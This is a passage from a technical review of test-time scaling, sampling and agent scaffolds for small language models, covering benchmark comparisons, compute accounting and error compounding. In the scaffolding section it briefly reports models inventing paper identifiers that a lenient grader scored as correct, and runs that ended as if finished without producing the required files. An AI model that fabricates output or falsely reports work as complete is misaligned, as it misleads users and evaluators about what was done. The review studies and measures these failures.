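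All these methods assume that the samples differ. Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested this assumption with three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They drew up to 64 answers to each of 120 open-ended requests, 80 questions with factual answers in prose and 50 mathematics problems.

Prose answers rarely match word for word, so the software grouped them by meaning. A separate model turned each answer into a list of numbers, which placed answers with similar meanings close together. The software then returned the most central answer from the largest group. For mathematics, it compared only the final results. GPT-4o mini, a closed model, scored the prose answers from 1 to 10.

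| Model | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, voting | Open-ended, one answer | Open-ended, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59% | 74% | 7.62 | 7.91 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 52% | 7.83 | 8.12 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19% | 29% | 7.92 | 8.10 |

Each voting figure is the best over several sample sizes, averaged over two runs. Voting added 10 to 29 percentage points in mathematics but at most 0.30 points out of 10 on the open-ended requests. It produced no measurable gain on the factual questions in the detailed analysis of the Qwen model.

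The open-ended samples were too similar for voting to help much. Asked "Should I buy a horse?", the Qwen model opened all 64 answers the same way and varied only the factors it listed. With eight samples per request, the largest group of similar answers typically contained 97% of the samples. The figure was 38% for the base version of the model, which had not been trained to follow instructions. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave answers just as uniform as the 3-billion one, though Ahmed and Elafifi tested it on only 20 requests. They conclude that instruction training, not small size, is the likely cause.

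They also tried to restore variety by raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. Going from 1.0 to 1.5 lowered the quality of a single answer by 0.81 points. Voting recovered only 0.17 of that, leaving the result 0.64 points below a single answer at 1.0.

The study is small, and its models date from 2024 and are not reasoning models. The large gains in mathematics are uncertain because they come from only 50 problems. On a larger set of 200, the Qwen model improved from 59% to 67.5%. The scores for prose depend mainly on one judge, although two of the researchers rated 100 answers blind and ranked them in a similar order.

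The voting method also selects the most typical answer, which may not be the best. Answers that share a template can differ in substance and still be grouped together, so a good outside judge might have more to choose from than these results suggest. The small models were poor at judging their own answers. When Ahmed and Elafifi asked the Qwen model to pick from 16 of its own mathematics answers, it scored 12 points lower than it would have with its first answer.

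### Which tasks reward sampling

Sampling helps most when a model occasionally succeeds and a check almost never accepts a failure. Formal proofs fit this description best, followed by programs with thorough tests. Weak models have the most to gain from extra coverage, but they also need the strictest checks. Accepted answers are mostly right only if f, the chance of accepting a wrong answer, is below p / (1 − p), where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts therefore needs a check that accepts fewer than about one failure in a thousand, while a model that succeeds half the time can use a much looser one.

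For math problems with short answers, sampling a few dozen answers and taking the most common one is usually worthwhile if the model already gives the right answer more often than any other. When software tests are thin, improving them will probably help more than sampling hundreds more attempts. Like longer reasoning, sampling cannot supply facts missing from the weights. For advice or essays from a small instruction-trained model, one answer is nearly as good as 64.

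## Have small models really matched much larger ones?

Several studies report that small models beat models 8 to 135 times their size. In most of these comparisons, the small model could search through many answers or reason at length, while the larger model answered once. On school and competition mathematics, the small models' gains can make up for a large difference in size. But when the larger model can also search or reason at length, it usually does better than the small one.

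### The best-known claims

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues tested a Google model, PaLM 2-S*, on 500 problems from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics. They fine-tuned one copy to revise its own wrong answers and another to score each step of a solution. They compared the results with those of a model about 14 times larger that answered each problem once. At equal total compute, the small model generally won on easy and medium problems and lost on the hardest ones. On the hardest fifth, none of their search methods made much progress. A recent survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still cites this work as evidence that smaller models can win on "difficult reasoning tasks". That is true of the benchmark as a whole, but the result depends on the problems being fairly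 easy for the small model.

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) made much bolder claims. In most tests, the small models generated up to 256 answers per problem, and a verifier scored each step. In beam search, one of the methods used, the model might write 16 versions of the next step. The verifier keeps the best four, the model writes four continuations of each, and this repeats until the solutions are complete. The larger models wrote a single chain of reasoning.

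| Small model with search | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Larger model, one answer | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 76.4% | 10.0% | GPT-4o | 74.6% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.6% | 30.0% | Llama-3.1-405B | 71.4% | 23.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95.2% | 83.3% | o1 | 94.8% | 79.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 95.2% | 83.3% | DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 79.8% |

The abstract lists the 7-billion-parameter model as beating DeepSeek-R1 on both MATH-500 and the AIME, but the model scored lower than R1 on MATH-500. Its lead on the AIME is about one problem out of 30, and the half-billion model's lead over GPT-4o there is less than one problem. In the comparison from the paper's title, a 1-billion Llama model with 512 samples beat the 405-billion one on MATH-500, 72.2% to 71.4%, but lost on the AIME, 10.0% to 23.3%.

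*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs no separate verifier. The model first writes a set of candidate solutions. The software then repeatedly gives the model small random groups of these candidates and prompts it to write an improved solution from each group. A candidate with a wrong answer can still contribute a correct step. After several rounds, the software picks one of the final solutions at random. With 16 candidates and ten rounds, the model writes about 160 solutions to each problem.

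Venkatraman and colleagues report that this method made Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which has 4 billion parameters, competitive with DeepSeek-R1 and with OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort. Their tests covered contest mathematics, programming, puzzles and graduate-level knowledge. Showing the model even two candidates at a time worked much better than having it revise a single one, so the gain comes partly from combining different attempts.

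The most recent comparison is of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B, when told to think step by step, beat the direct answers of a model eight times larger on three of five benchmarks. They recommend small models with extra reasoning as a cheaper way to get close to a large model's accuracy.

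### What counts as equal compute

Snell and colleagues included training in their comparison. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train and M times as much to run. If the small model is to use the same total, it can spend

M + 3(M − 1)/R

times its usual inference compute, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it was trained on. With M = 14 and R = 0.16, the small model gets about 258 times its usual compute. With R = 22, which represents heavy use, it gets only about 16 times. The small model did best in the first case. In the second, it kept its advantage on easy questions, but the larger model was often better on hard ones.

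Someone who downloads a finished model does not pay for its training, so savings on training don't help them. They care about the cost of running each model, so their situation is closer to the case with heavy use.

The verifier also adds to the compute needed to run the small model. *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (2026) gives a formula that adds up the operations of every model, including the verifier that scores the answers. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters writes 256 answers of 1,000 tokens each. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 5.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, fewer than the 8.1 × 10¹⁴ that a 405-billion-parameter model needs for a single answer of the same length. But if a verifier with 7 billion parameters reads every answer, it uses another 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which brings the total to about five times that of the large model. For the small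 model and verifier together to use less compute than the large model, the verifier would need fewer than about 600 million parameters.

Liu and colleagues used verifiers with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, but their compute comparison leaves out the compute the verifiers used. It lists 3.1 × 10¹⁷ operations for the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 4.3 × 10¹⁷ for the 405-billion-parameter one. If a 7-billion-parameter verifier read each token once, the small model's total, including the verifier, would be 2.4 times the large model's, and with a 72-billion-parameter verifier it would be 18 times.

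Their comparison with DeepSeek-R1 also seems to overstate R1's inference compute by counting all 671 billion of its parameters. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Counting only those lowers its compute from 4.0 × 10¹⁸ to about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model used 8.2 × 10¹⁷, nearly four times as much as R1, even without a verifier.

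A count of operations also leaves out the time the hardware spends moving data. For each new token, the hardware must reread stored results for all the earlier ones, and using a smaller model reduces this reading surprisingly little. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose weights take up 1.2 GB but whose stored results for 32,000 tokens take up 3.5 GB. A Qwen3 model more than fifty times larger needs only 8 GB to store its results for the same text.

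After accounting for this, Sadhukhan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, letting each reason longer or draw more samples. Below about 14 billion parameters, moving to a larger model was a better use of resources than either method. For the distilled R1 models, the threshold was about 7 billion. These estimates assume a data-centre processor that serves many requests together, which spreads the work of loading the weights across them. On a home computer handling one request, loading the weights matters more. This favours small models, so the threshold there may be lower.

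The small models' results are still useful. A person with one consumer machine can run a 3-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter verifier but doesn't have the memory for a 405-billion-parameter model, so searching with the small model may be the better option for them even if it is less efficient. But the calculations are evidence against the claim that searching with a small model generally takes less compute than using a large one to get the same answer.

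### When the larger model gets the same help

Liu and colleagues also applied their search methods to larger models, though these results are less well known. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 for models from one family.

| Qwen2.5 model | One answer | With search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 31.6% | 76.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 85.6% |
| 3 billion | 64.0% | 87.6% |
| 7 billion | 76.8% | 91.0% |
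| 14 billion | 80.2% | 91.0% |
| 32 billion | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| 72 billion | 83.8% | 91.8% |

With search, the 1.5-billion-parameter model beats the 72-billion-parameter model when the larger model answers only once, but trails it by 6.2 points when both use search. But among models with 7 billion parameters or more, scores with search are almost the same. One explanation is that a 7-billion-parameter model can already solve nearly every problem on this test that the method can solve. Another is that all the models rely on the same verifiers and make the same mistakes.

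The size of the verifier matters here too. Elsewhere, Liu and colleagues report that the 7B model scored 88.0% with a 7B verifier and 91.0% with a 72B one. The 91.0% in the table therefore almost certainly comes from a system that includes a 72B model. It's still a good result, but it doesn't show what a 7B model can do without a large one.

On harder problems, search made up for much less of the difference in model size. The same 7-billion-parameter model with the 72-billion-parameter verifier scored only 36.7% on the AIME. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 63.3% with a single answer and 83.3% with search. Most of the distilled model's success against o1 and R1 therefore came from its training on a much larger model's reasoning.

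The vision-language results are the clearest comparison of the two models under equal treatment, because both models come from the same family and neither uses a verifier. The last column shows the average time per question on a data-centre processor.

| Model and method | MMStar | RealWorldQA | HallusionBench | WeMath | LogicVista | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, direct answer | 72.7 | 77.3 | 74.8 | 66.0 | 44.4 | 0.2 |
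| 4B, step by step | 68.6 | 69.8 | 75.5 | 71.6 | 57.6 | 5.9 |
| 4B, voting | 71.1 | 72.6 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 63.0 | 44.8 |
| 32B, step by step | 74.9 | 74.6 | 78.1 | 79.4 | 66.5 | 12.2 |

Sammani and colleagues say they compare the models at a fixed compute budget. They find that at about nine seconds per question, the small model matches or beats the large one on three of the five benchmarks. But the large model takes only 0.2 seconds to answer directly. When it also reasons step by step, it beats the small model's voting on all five benchmarks in about a quarter of the time.

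A stricter comparison would stop the large model after 5.9 seconds, the time the small model took. Sammani and colleagues ran a similar test in which they cut off the large model's reasoning at 300 tokens. This lowered its score by at most 7.3 points on any benchmark, and it still scored higher on all five than the small model did with its full reasoning. They don't give running times for this test, so the shortened answers may have taken longer than 5.9 seconds.

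Recursive self-aggregation also helps strong models. Venkatraman and colleagues used it to raise the score of Google's Gemini 3 Flash from 37.78% to 59.31% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Their main comparison for the 4-billion-parameter model is with R1 and o3-mini running without the method, so it does not show how far behind the small model would be if all three used it.

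### Known answers, old tests and old opponents

A search method can look better than it is if its settings depend on information that users don't have. Snell and colleagues chose a strategy for each problem according to its difficulty, which they measured by drawing 2,048 answers per problem and checking them against the known solutions. Those 2,048 answers are eight times the largest search budget they tested, and they didn't count them in the compute used. To avoid fitting the settings to the test, they chose strategies on one half of the problems and scored them on the other. Most of the benefit remained when they estimated difficulty from the verifier's scores instead, but the comparison with the 14-times-larger model used difficulty measured from the known solutions.

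Liu and colleagues also defined the best strategy as the one that produces the most correct answers, and grouped problems by each model's measured accuracy. Both steps require knowing the correct answers, which a user with a new problem would not. The other two studies avoid this difficulty because aggregation picks its final answer at random and the vision-language study uses fixed prompts.

Leaked test problems are harder to rule out. The MATH problems have been public since 2021, and Liu and colleagues say that their verifiers' training data included MATH data. That data may not have included the 500 test problems, but the verifiers were still scoring a familiar kind of problem. The 2024 AIME was not in the verifiers' training data, but the contest took place months before Alibaba released the Qwen2.5 models, so its problems and solutions were already online.

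The timing of two tests favours the 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The 2025 AIME and a Harvard–MIT contest took place in February 2025. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 came out that July and could have trained on the problems, while the original versions of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could not have, because they came out in January. This does not show that the small model memorised any answers. A comparison on problems newer than all the models would show whether the timing mattered.

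The large models in these comparisons are also old. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B date from 2024, and better training has since done more than search to help small models catch up with them on mathematics. The distilled 7-billion-parameter model from January 2025 scores nearly seven times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME when each gives one answer. Matching GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence of how a small model with search compares with a large model released in 2026.

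### Training small models for repeated sampling

In the studies so far, researchers added inference compute to models that were already trained. A developer who expects users to draw many samples could plan for this during training. The Chinchilla rule, the usual guide to training, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. It gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute but ignores the compute needed to run the model later.

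Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add this cost. With N parameters, D training tokens and k samples per question, they look for the best result within two limits:

6ND ≤ training budget and 2Nk ≤ inference budget.

Halving N allows twice as much training text and twice as many samples. One version of their law predicts the loss, a measure of error, as

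L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where researchers estimate the constants from many trained models. Each of the last three terms shrinks as the model gets larger, trains on more text or draws more samples. Without the last term, this is the Chinchilla law. Once k depends on the inference budget, the best model is much smaller and trains on far more text than the usual rule recommends.

Roberts and colleagues fitted the law to 106 models and tested it by training small models for much longer than is conventional. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters reached 49.9% coverage, while the best conventionally trained model with the same training and inference budgets, which had 455 million parameters, reached 27.3%. The smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and could draw about 27 samples, while the larger one was trained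 on about 20 tokens per parameter and could draw two. The long-trained models had higher coverage on all eight tasks, but on some tasks both kinds of model nearly always failed. On a set of elementary science questions, for example, coverage was 0.14% for the long-trained model and 0.07% for the conventional one.

Fine-tuning reduced the advantage in some cases but did not remove it. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the small model still led by 66.8% to 57.6% after one form of fine-tuning. The models had at most 901 million parameters and the tasks were simple, so applying the law to models thirty times larger is a big extrapolation. The law is also based only on coverage. If identifying a correct sample takes a lot of compute, that would shift the balance back towards larger models.

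Developers of small open models already train them this way, mainly to make them cheaper to run. The training compute that Liu and colleagues list for Llama-3.2-3B corresponds to 9 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter. If the law holds at that scale, these models are unusually well suited to repeated sampling, even if their developers didn't plan for it.

### How much size extra compute can replace

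With extra inference compute, a small model can match one ten or more times its size on school and competition mathematics of moderate difficulty, provided the larger model answers only once. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-parameter model with search scores about the same on MATH-500 as the 7-billion model without it, which is 14 times larger. The 1.5-billion model with search matches the 72-billion model, which is 48 times larger, but part of that gain may come from the verifier, which is as large as the 72-billion model. On visual reasoning, step-by-step answers alone can let a small model match one eight times its size.

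If both models get the same help, the evidence supports a small model matching one larger by a much smaller factor. On MATH-500 the factor may still be about ten, since the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models score within a point of each other. In the vision-language tests, the 32-billion model beats the 4-billion one on all five benchmarks when both reason step by step or both use voting, so the factor there is less than eight.

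The size difference that extra inference compute can make up for also shrinks as problems get harder for the small model. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a simplified mathematical model, where extra sampling beats extra training only if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough. On tasks that depend mainly on seeing details, extra compute may not make up for smaller size at all. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's score on RealWorldQA, a test of spatial understanding, from 71.8 to 69.8, while the larger model scored 77.3 by answering directly.

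For a home user, the results favour starting with the largest model that fits in memory and runs at a bearable speed, then adding samples. One consumer machine can easily hold models at the thresholds of 7 and 14 billion parameters that Sadhukhan and colleagues found, so many users can pass those thresholds before they need extra samples.

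## What does scaffolding add to a small model?

Longer reasoning and repeated sampling use only the information already in the model's weights and prompt. A scaffold also brings in new information, such as the contents of a file or the result of a failed test. On tasks with many steps, changing the scaffold can raise a small model's score as much as switching to a model several times larger. Much of this gain comes from preventing simple failures, such as repeating one failed command until the run ends.

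### One repair, part by part

Suppose the date-counting program that treats 1900 as a leap year is part of a project with 200 files. If the scaffold didn't run the model's commands and return each result, the model would have to guess what the files contain.

A small model's context can't hold all 200 files, so the scaffold gives it retrieval tools to find and open short passages. The model searches for the name of the date function, gets back two file names, and opens forty lines from one of them.

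The model then has to use a fixed format to request a change, often JSON, which puts data in named fields. Small models often get the format wrong. If the model leaves out the field for the new text, for example, the scaffold can return an error that names the missing field, and the model can correct the request and send it again.

Some scaffolds also split the work into steps and keep a short task list in the prompt, because a model that has just read several long files may lose track of what the user wanted. Others pass a step to a subagent, which is a separate session of the model with its own instructions and an empty history.

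The model's first repair treats every century year as an ordinary year. The scaffold runs the tests, which show that the dates around 1900 and 2100 are now correct but one around 2000 is wrong. Given the failed test, the model adds the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years, and all ten tests then pass. Without the tests, the model would probably have stopped after the first repair. If it had kept sending the same faulty edit, a retry rule in the scaffold could have blocked the repeats and prompted it to try something else.

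### Five scaffolds on the same small models

In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) ran four small models in five scaffolds to measure how much the scaffold matters. The models were IBM's Granite 4.2, with 3.7 billion parameters, and three from the Qwen3.5 family. In each of the 18 tasks, the model had to produce specific files, such as a cleaned data set or a report, which a program scored from 0 to 1. All 360 runs used a computer with an 8 GB graphics card and a context of 32,768 tokens, with reasoning turned off.

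| Model | Mingbird | pi | goose | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 billion | 0.664 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| 1.9 billion | 0.593 | 0.409 | 0.372 | 0.295 | 0.029 |
| 3.7 billion | 0.762 | 0.714 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 0.279 |
| 4.7 billion | 0.968 | 0.893 | 0.718 | 0.632 | 0.150 |

The smallest model running in Mingbird outscored the 1.9-billion-parameter model in every other scaffold, and slightly outscored the 4.7-billion-parameter model in OpenCode. But Wang and Huang built Mingbird and wrote the tasks, modelling them on the tasks they had used to develop it. The smallest model's score in Mingbird was also unstable, with two more rounds giving 0.503 and 0.431.

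The lead over goose is more reliable. Wang and Huang repeated that comparison at 0.75 and 4.7 billion parameters, and the gap stayed about the same. Only these two of their four planned comparisons with goose remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple tests.

Runs that reached their time limit score zero in the table. Counting the files those runs had already written raises pi's score with the Granite model from 0.714 to 0.869, slightly above Mingbird's 0.841. At that size, pi was slower but produced work of about the same quality.

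An earlier paper, *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), compared the Mingbird scaffold with three others in 288 runs. It used models with about 2 and 4 billion parameters, plus two controls with 12 and 35 billion, which are larger than Mingbird was designed for. Mingbird averaged 0.886 across the four models, and the best of the other scaffolds averaged 0.631. With the 2-billion-parameter model, the gap was larger, 0.821 to 0.271. In the other three scaffolds, 53 of that model's 54 runs stopped within two minutes, and 31 of them scored zero. The time limit was at least ninety minutes, so giving the model more time would have made little difference.

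### Which parts make the difference

Mingbird's main design idea is to check the files before accepting the model's claim that the work is finished. In the earlier paper, turning off five of its six completion features lowered the score by 0.152 (95% confidence interval 0.064 to 0.246). Putting the same instructions in the prompt did not close the gap between Mingbird and the other scaffolds. In the later experiment, removing all six checks lowered scores by 0.080 and 0.117 for the two smallest models and hardly changed them for the two larger ones. None of these differences was statistically significant. The checks may help, but they probably explain only a small part of Mingbird's lead of about 0.5 at the smallest model size.

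A rule against repetition seems to matter more. Mingbird blocks a tool after eight uses in a row, or an identical command after four. When Wang and Huang turned this rule off, the smallest model's average score fell by 0.411. On eight of the 18 tasks, the model wrote required files only with the rule on, and the reverse happened on no task. Each task had one run per setting, and repeating a run with a model this size changes its score by about 0.37 on average, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

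One task shows how the rule helps. In pi, the smallest model asked for a directory listing 274 times, 273 of them identically. Each request failed because the model had not put quotation marks around a file path, and the error messages eventually filled the context. In Mingbird, the same model also began to repeat itself, but the scaffold blocked the command and cut the context from 7,033 tokens to 2,237. The model then finished the task with a score of 0.786.

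Simply ending a run that repeats itself works less well. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five large models in several scaffolds, including OpenHands, which stops a run after repeated identical failures. OpenHands stopped 55 runs this way, and only one scored above zero. Of the 55 runs, 48 used Kimi K3, which kept requesting an edit without supplying the new text. On one task, Kimi had completed its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it, and the same design passed in two other scaffolds. Large models can therefore fail because of formatting too.

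Adding parts to a scaffold does not always help. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, added parts one at a time to mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that works through the command line. They used two large models and 200 tasks of writing a whole program from scratch.

| Added part | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for finding, reading and editing files | +4.57 points | +3.54 points |
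| Subagents with jobs specific to the task | +5.91 points | +4.46 points |
| Automatic shortening of the context | −4.86 points | −3.85 points |
| All parts together | +7.37 points | +6.21 points |

Task lists gave small gains, and general-purpose subagents lowered both models' scores. Hu and colleagues think shortening the context hurt because it removed requirements and debugging details that the model needed later. In Mingbird, however, cutting the context helped the smallest model because its context was full of repeated errors, so the effect depends on what the scaffold removes.

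### Better work or fewer formatting failures?

Some of the largest gaps in the table of five scaffolds are poor measures of the models' ability to do the tasks. Mini-SWE-agent requires every reply to contain a command in a set format. The 4.7-billion-parameter model kept breaking this format, which ended 16 of its 18 runs. These failures account for most of the difference between its scores of 0.150 in Mini-SWE-agent and 0.968 in Mingbird. In pi, which uses a different format, the model came within 0.075 of its Mingbird score.

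The operating system caused other failures. Wang and Huang ran everything on Windows, but the models often wrote Linux-style file paths. With the smallest model, 11 of pi's 18 runs hit the same path error, and nine of those 11 produced none of the required files. Mingbird avoids the problem by listing directories through a dedicated tool. Pi would probably do better on Linux.

Fixing such failures gives users files they would not otherwise have, but it does not make the model better at solving the task. To separate the two effects, Wang and Huang compared scaffolds on the tasks where both had produced files. With the smallest model, Mingbird still led pi by 0.443 and goose by 0.439, so it did more than prevent empty runs. With the 1.9-billion-parameter model, these gaps shrank to 0.016 and 0.032, so most of Mingbird's advantage there came from runs in which the other scaffolds produced nothing.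 With the 4.7-billion-parameter model, pi always produced files, and Mingbird's small lead came from completing more of each task.

The scoring program mainly checks for required files, sections and phrases, so work with errors can still score high. Two reviewers examined 34 outputs with full marks and independently agreed that eight had wrong content. In one task, the smallest model had to list research papers by their identifiers. It received full marks in both Mingbird and pi, although its Mingbird output contained 28 identifiers, 22 of them invented, and its pi output contained only the 18 correct ones.

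An evaluator who looks only at how a run ended would also count some failures as successes. Across all five scaffolds, 127 runs left none of the required files, but 85 of them ended normally, as if the work were done.

### When a model is too weak for its scaffold

A scaffold can only help a model that can use it. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B solved 6.2% of the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model on successful runs by stronger models and then used reinforcement learning. It reached 55.0% in a simpler scaffold with three tools. A Qwen3 model with only 4 billion parameters reached 30.0% after the same kind of training. Whether a small model can benefit from a scaffold therefore depends on whether it has learned to work with tools, which users can teach it by fine-tuning.

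Comparisons between models also suggest that size matters less than this kind of training. On 300 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, Hu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, gained little when moved from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode, which has many more features. It took only about nine steps per task in OpenCode, while the later DeepSeek-V3.1 took 75 and gained more. Among the small models, Granite never broke mini-SWE-agent's format badly enough to end a run, although the larger Qwen model did so on most tasks. But Granite scored zero in OpenCode, so the threshold differs for each pairing of model and scaffold.

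Heavy compression can also make a model too weak for any scaffold. Wang and Huang tested four compressed versions of Granite in two scaffolds.

| Bits per weight | Mingbird | pi |
|---|---|---|
| 6.50 | 0.860 | 0.568 |
| 4.85 | 0.822 | 0.493 |
| 3.63 | 0.458 | 0.195 |
| 3.15 | 0.029 | 0.000 |

Compressing the model to 4.85 bits had little effect in Mingbird, but at 3.15 bits the model could do almost nothing in either scaffold. At the two higher precision levels, pi did worse than Mingbird mostly because some of its runs reached the time limit with much of the work done.

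### Sampling whole runs

Scaffolding can also be combined with repeated sampling, where the model attempts the whole task several times. Sun and colleagues had their 32-billion-parameter model attempt each of the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified eight times. Three times for each attempt, a verifier of the same size predicted a test report and marked the repair pass or fail. The software then submitted the repair with the best average. The share of problems solved rose from 55.0% to 68.2%.

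This estimate is unrealistic for users because, as Sun and colleagues describe it, the verifier's input includes the benchmark's own tests and a correct reference repair, neither of which exists for a new bug. Two earlier verifiers, which judged the record of each run, raised the score to only 59.4% and 59.6% with eight attempts, so a gain of four or five points is a better guide for a user without tests. Sun and colleagues also list gains of 6 to 17 points for four other 32-billion-parameter models that chose among 8 or 16 runs.

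Small models may have more to gain from extra runs because their results vary more. *PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in four scaffolds on 67 multilingual office tasks. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the small model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 0.682 in its best round. Taking the best of three runs on each task raised its average to 0.822. Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code improved only from 0.923 to 0.927. The benchmark's grader picked the best runs, so the best-of-three scores are upper limits for a user who can't check the work as precisely.

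### Do scaffolds level models or multiply their abilities?

One view is that scaffolds narrow the gap between models by supplying what the weaker ones lack. Two sets of results support this view, although none of the models compared was small. In public SWE-bench Verified results collected by Hu and colleagues, switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 13.6 points, from 52.8% to 66.4%, but raised the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet's score by only 5.5 points, from 64.9%. The stronger model had fewer failures left to fix, but this does not fully explain the difference, because OpenHands removed 29% of the remaining failures for the weaker model and 16% for the stronger one. In Hu and colleagues' own tests on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent was about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model and 2.7 for the strongest.

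The other view is that scaffolds multiply abilities a model already has. On harder and more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program, Hu and colleagues found that only the strongest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. A possible reason is that a scaffold can return a clear error message, but the model still has to work out what to do about it. Li, Zhou and colleagues examined detailed records of 192 points where something had gone wrong, and in 180 of them the model started the response itself.

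*PolyWorkBench* also partly supports the second view. Claude Opus 4.8's score varied by 0.225 between scaffolds, from 0.923 in Claude Code to 0.698 in Codex. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B varied by 0.127 according to the paper's appendix (0.120 in its main table), and Qwen3.6-27B by only 0.059. But GLM-5.1, a large model, varied by just 0.009, so strength alone does not determine how much the scaffold matters. A wide range can reflect a poor match with one scaffold as well as a large benefit from another.

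The experiment with five scaffolds can't settle the question for models below 5 billion parameters. Mingbird's lead over its best rival shrank as the models grew, which looks like levelling, but the spread among all five scaffolds showed no clear trend. Wang and Huang point out that the apparent trend depends on the measure. A scaffold that fails with nearly every model makes the spread seem to grow, and tasks the largest model completes perfectly make the lead seem to shrink.

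The two views may apply to different parts of a scaffold. Rules against repetition, clear error messages and checks for missing files mainly help models that make those mistakes, so they tend to narrow the gap between weak and strong models. Subagents and larger sets of tools are more likely to favour strong models, because the model must choose when and how to use them. Home users therefore have a reason to start with a simple scaffold that catches common mistakes, and to add more elaborate parts only if they improve the model's results.

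A small model in a good scaffold can outscore a much stronger model in a poor one. On the *PolyWorkBench* tasks, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.801 in Claude Code, higher than Claude Opus 4.8 scored in either Codex or OpenClaw. But Claude Opus 4.8 led by 0.122 when both models ran in Claude Code, the best scaffold for each.

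## Do the gains hold on long tasks?

A model has many chances to go wrong on a long task, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it. Scaffolds that check the work as it proceeds have recovered much of the resulting loss in performance for large models. As tasks get longer, the performance of most small models drops more than that of large ones, and there is little evidence on how much such checking would help them.

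### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 32 steps that must all be right, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance of completing the task is 0.95³², or about 19%. If the scaffold detects every failed step, undoes it and lets the model try once more, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing the task rises to 0.9975³², or about 92%.

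The second figure holds only if the scaffold can detect and undo failures. A failed software test is easy to detect, but a misread instruction may go unnoticed until the end, and a deleted file with no other copy can't be recovered. If the scaffold detects only half of the failures, the chance of completing the task falls to about 43%. The calculation also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which wasn't true of the small model that sent the same failed command 273 times.

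As with repeated sampling, weak models need stricter checks, especially when a task has many steps. Suppose the model can retry each step any number of times, but the check accepts 5% of wrong results. A model that is right 95% of the time on each attempt completes all 32 steps about 92% of the time, while one that is right half the time completes them only about 21% of the time.

An average reliability can also hide differences between tasks. A model that is 99% reliable per step on half of its tasks and 91% on the other half averages 95%, but it completes about 39% of 32-step tasks, compared with 19% for a model that is 95% reliable per step on every task.

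### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, uses the time a skilled person needs as its measure of task length. An agent is a model working in a scaffold, and its 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human time. If h is the time horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is then

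S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom, as Forethought's version of the essay explains. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. An agent with a one-hour horizon reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99% on tasks of about 52 seconds. Ord offered the model as a baseline and did not claim that the risk of failure was exactly constant.

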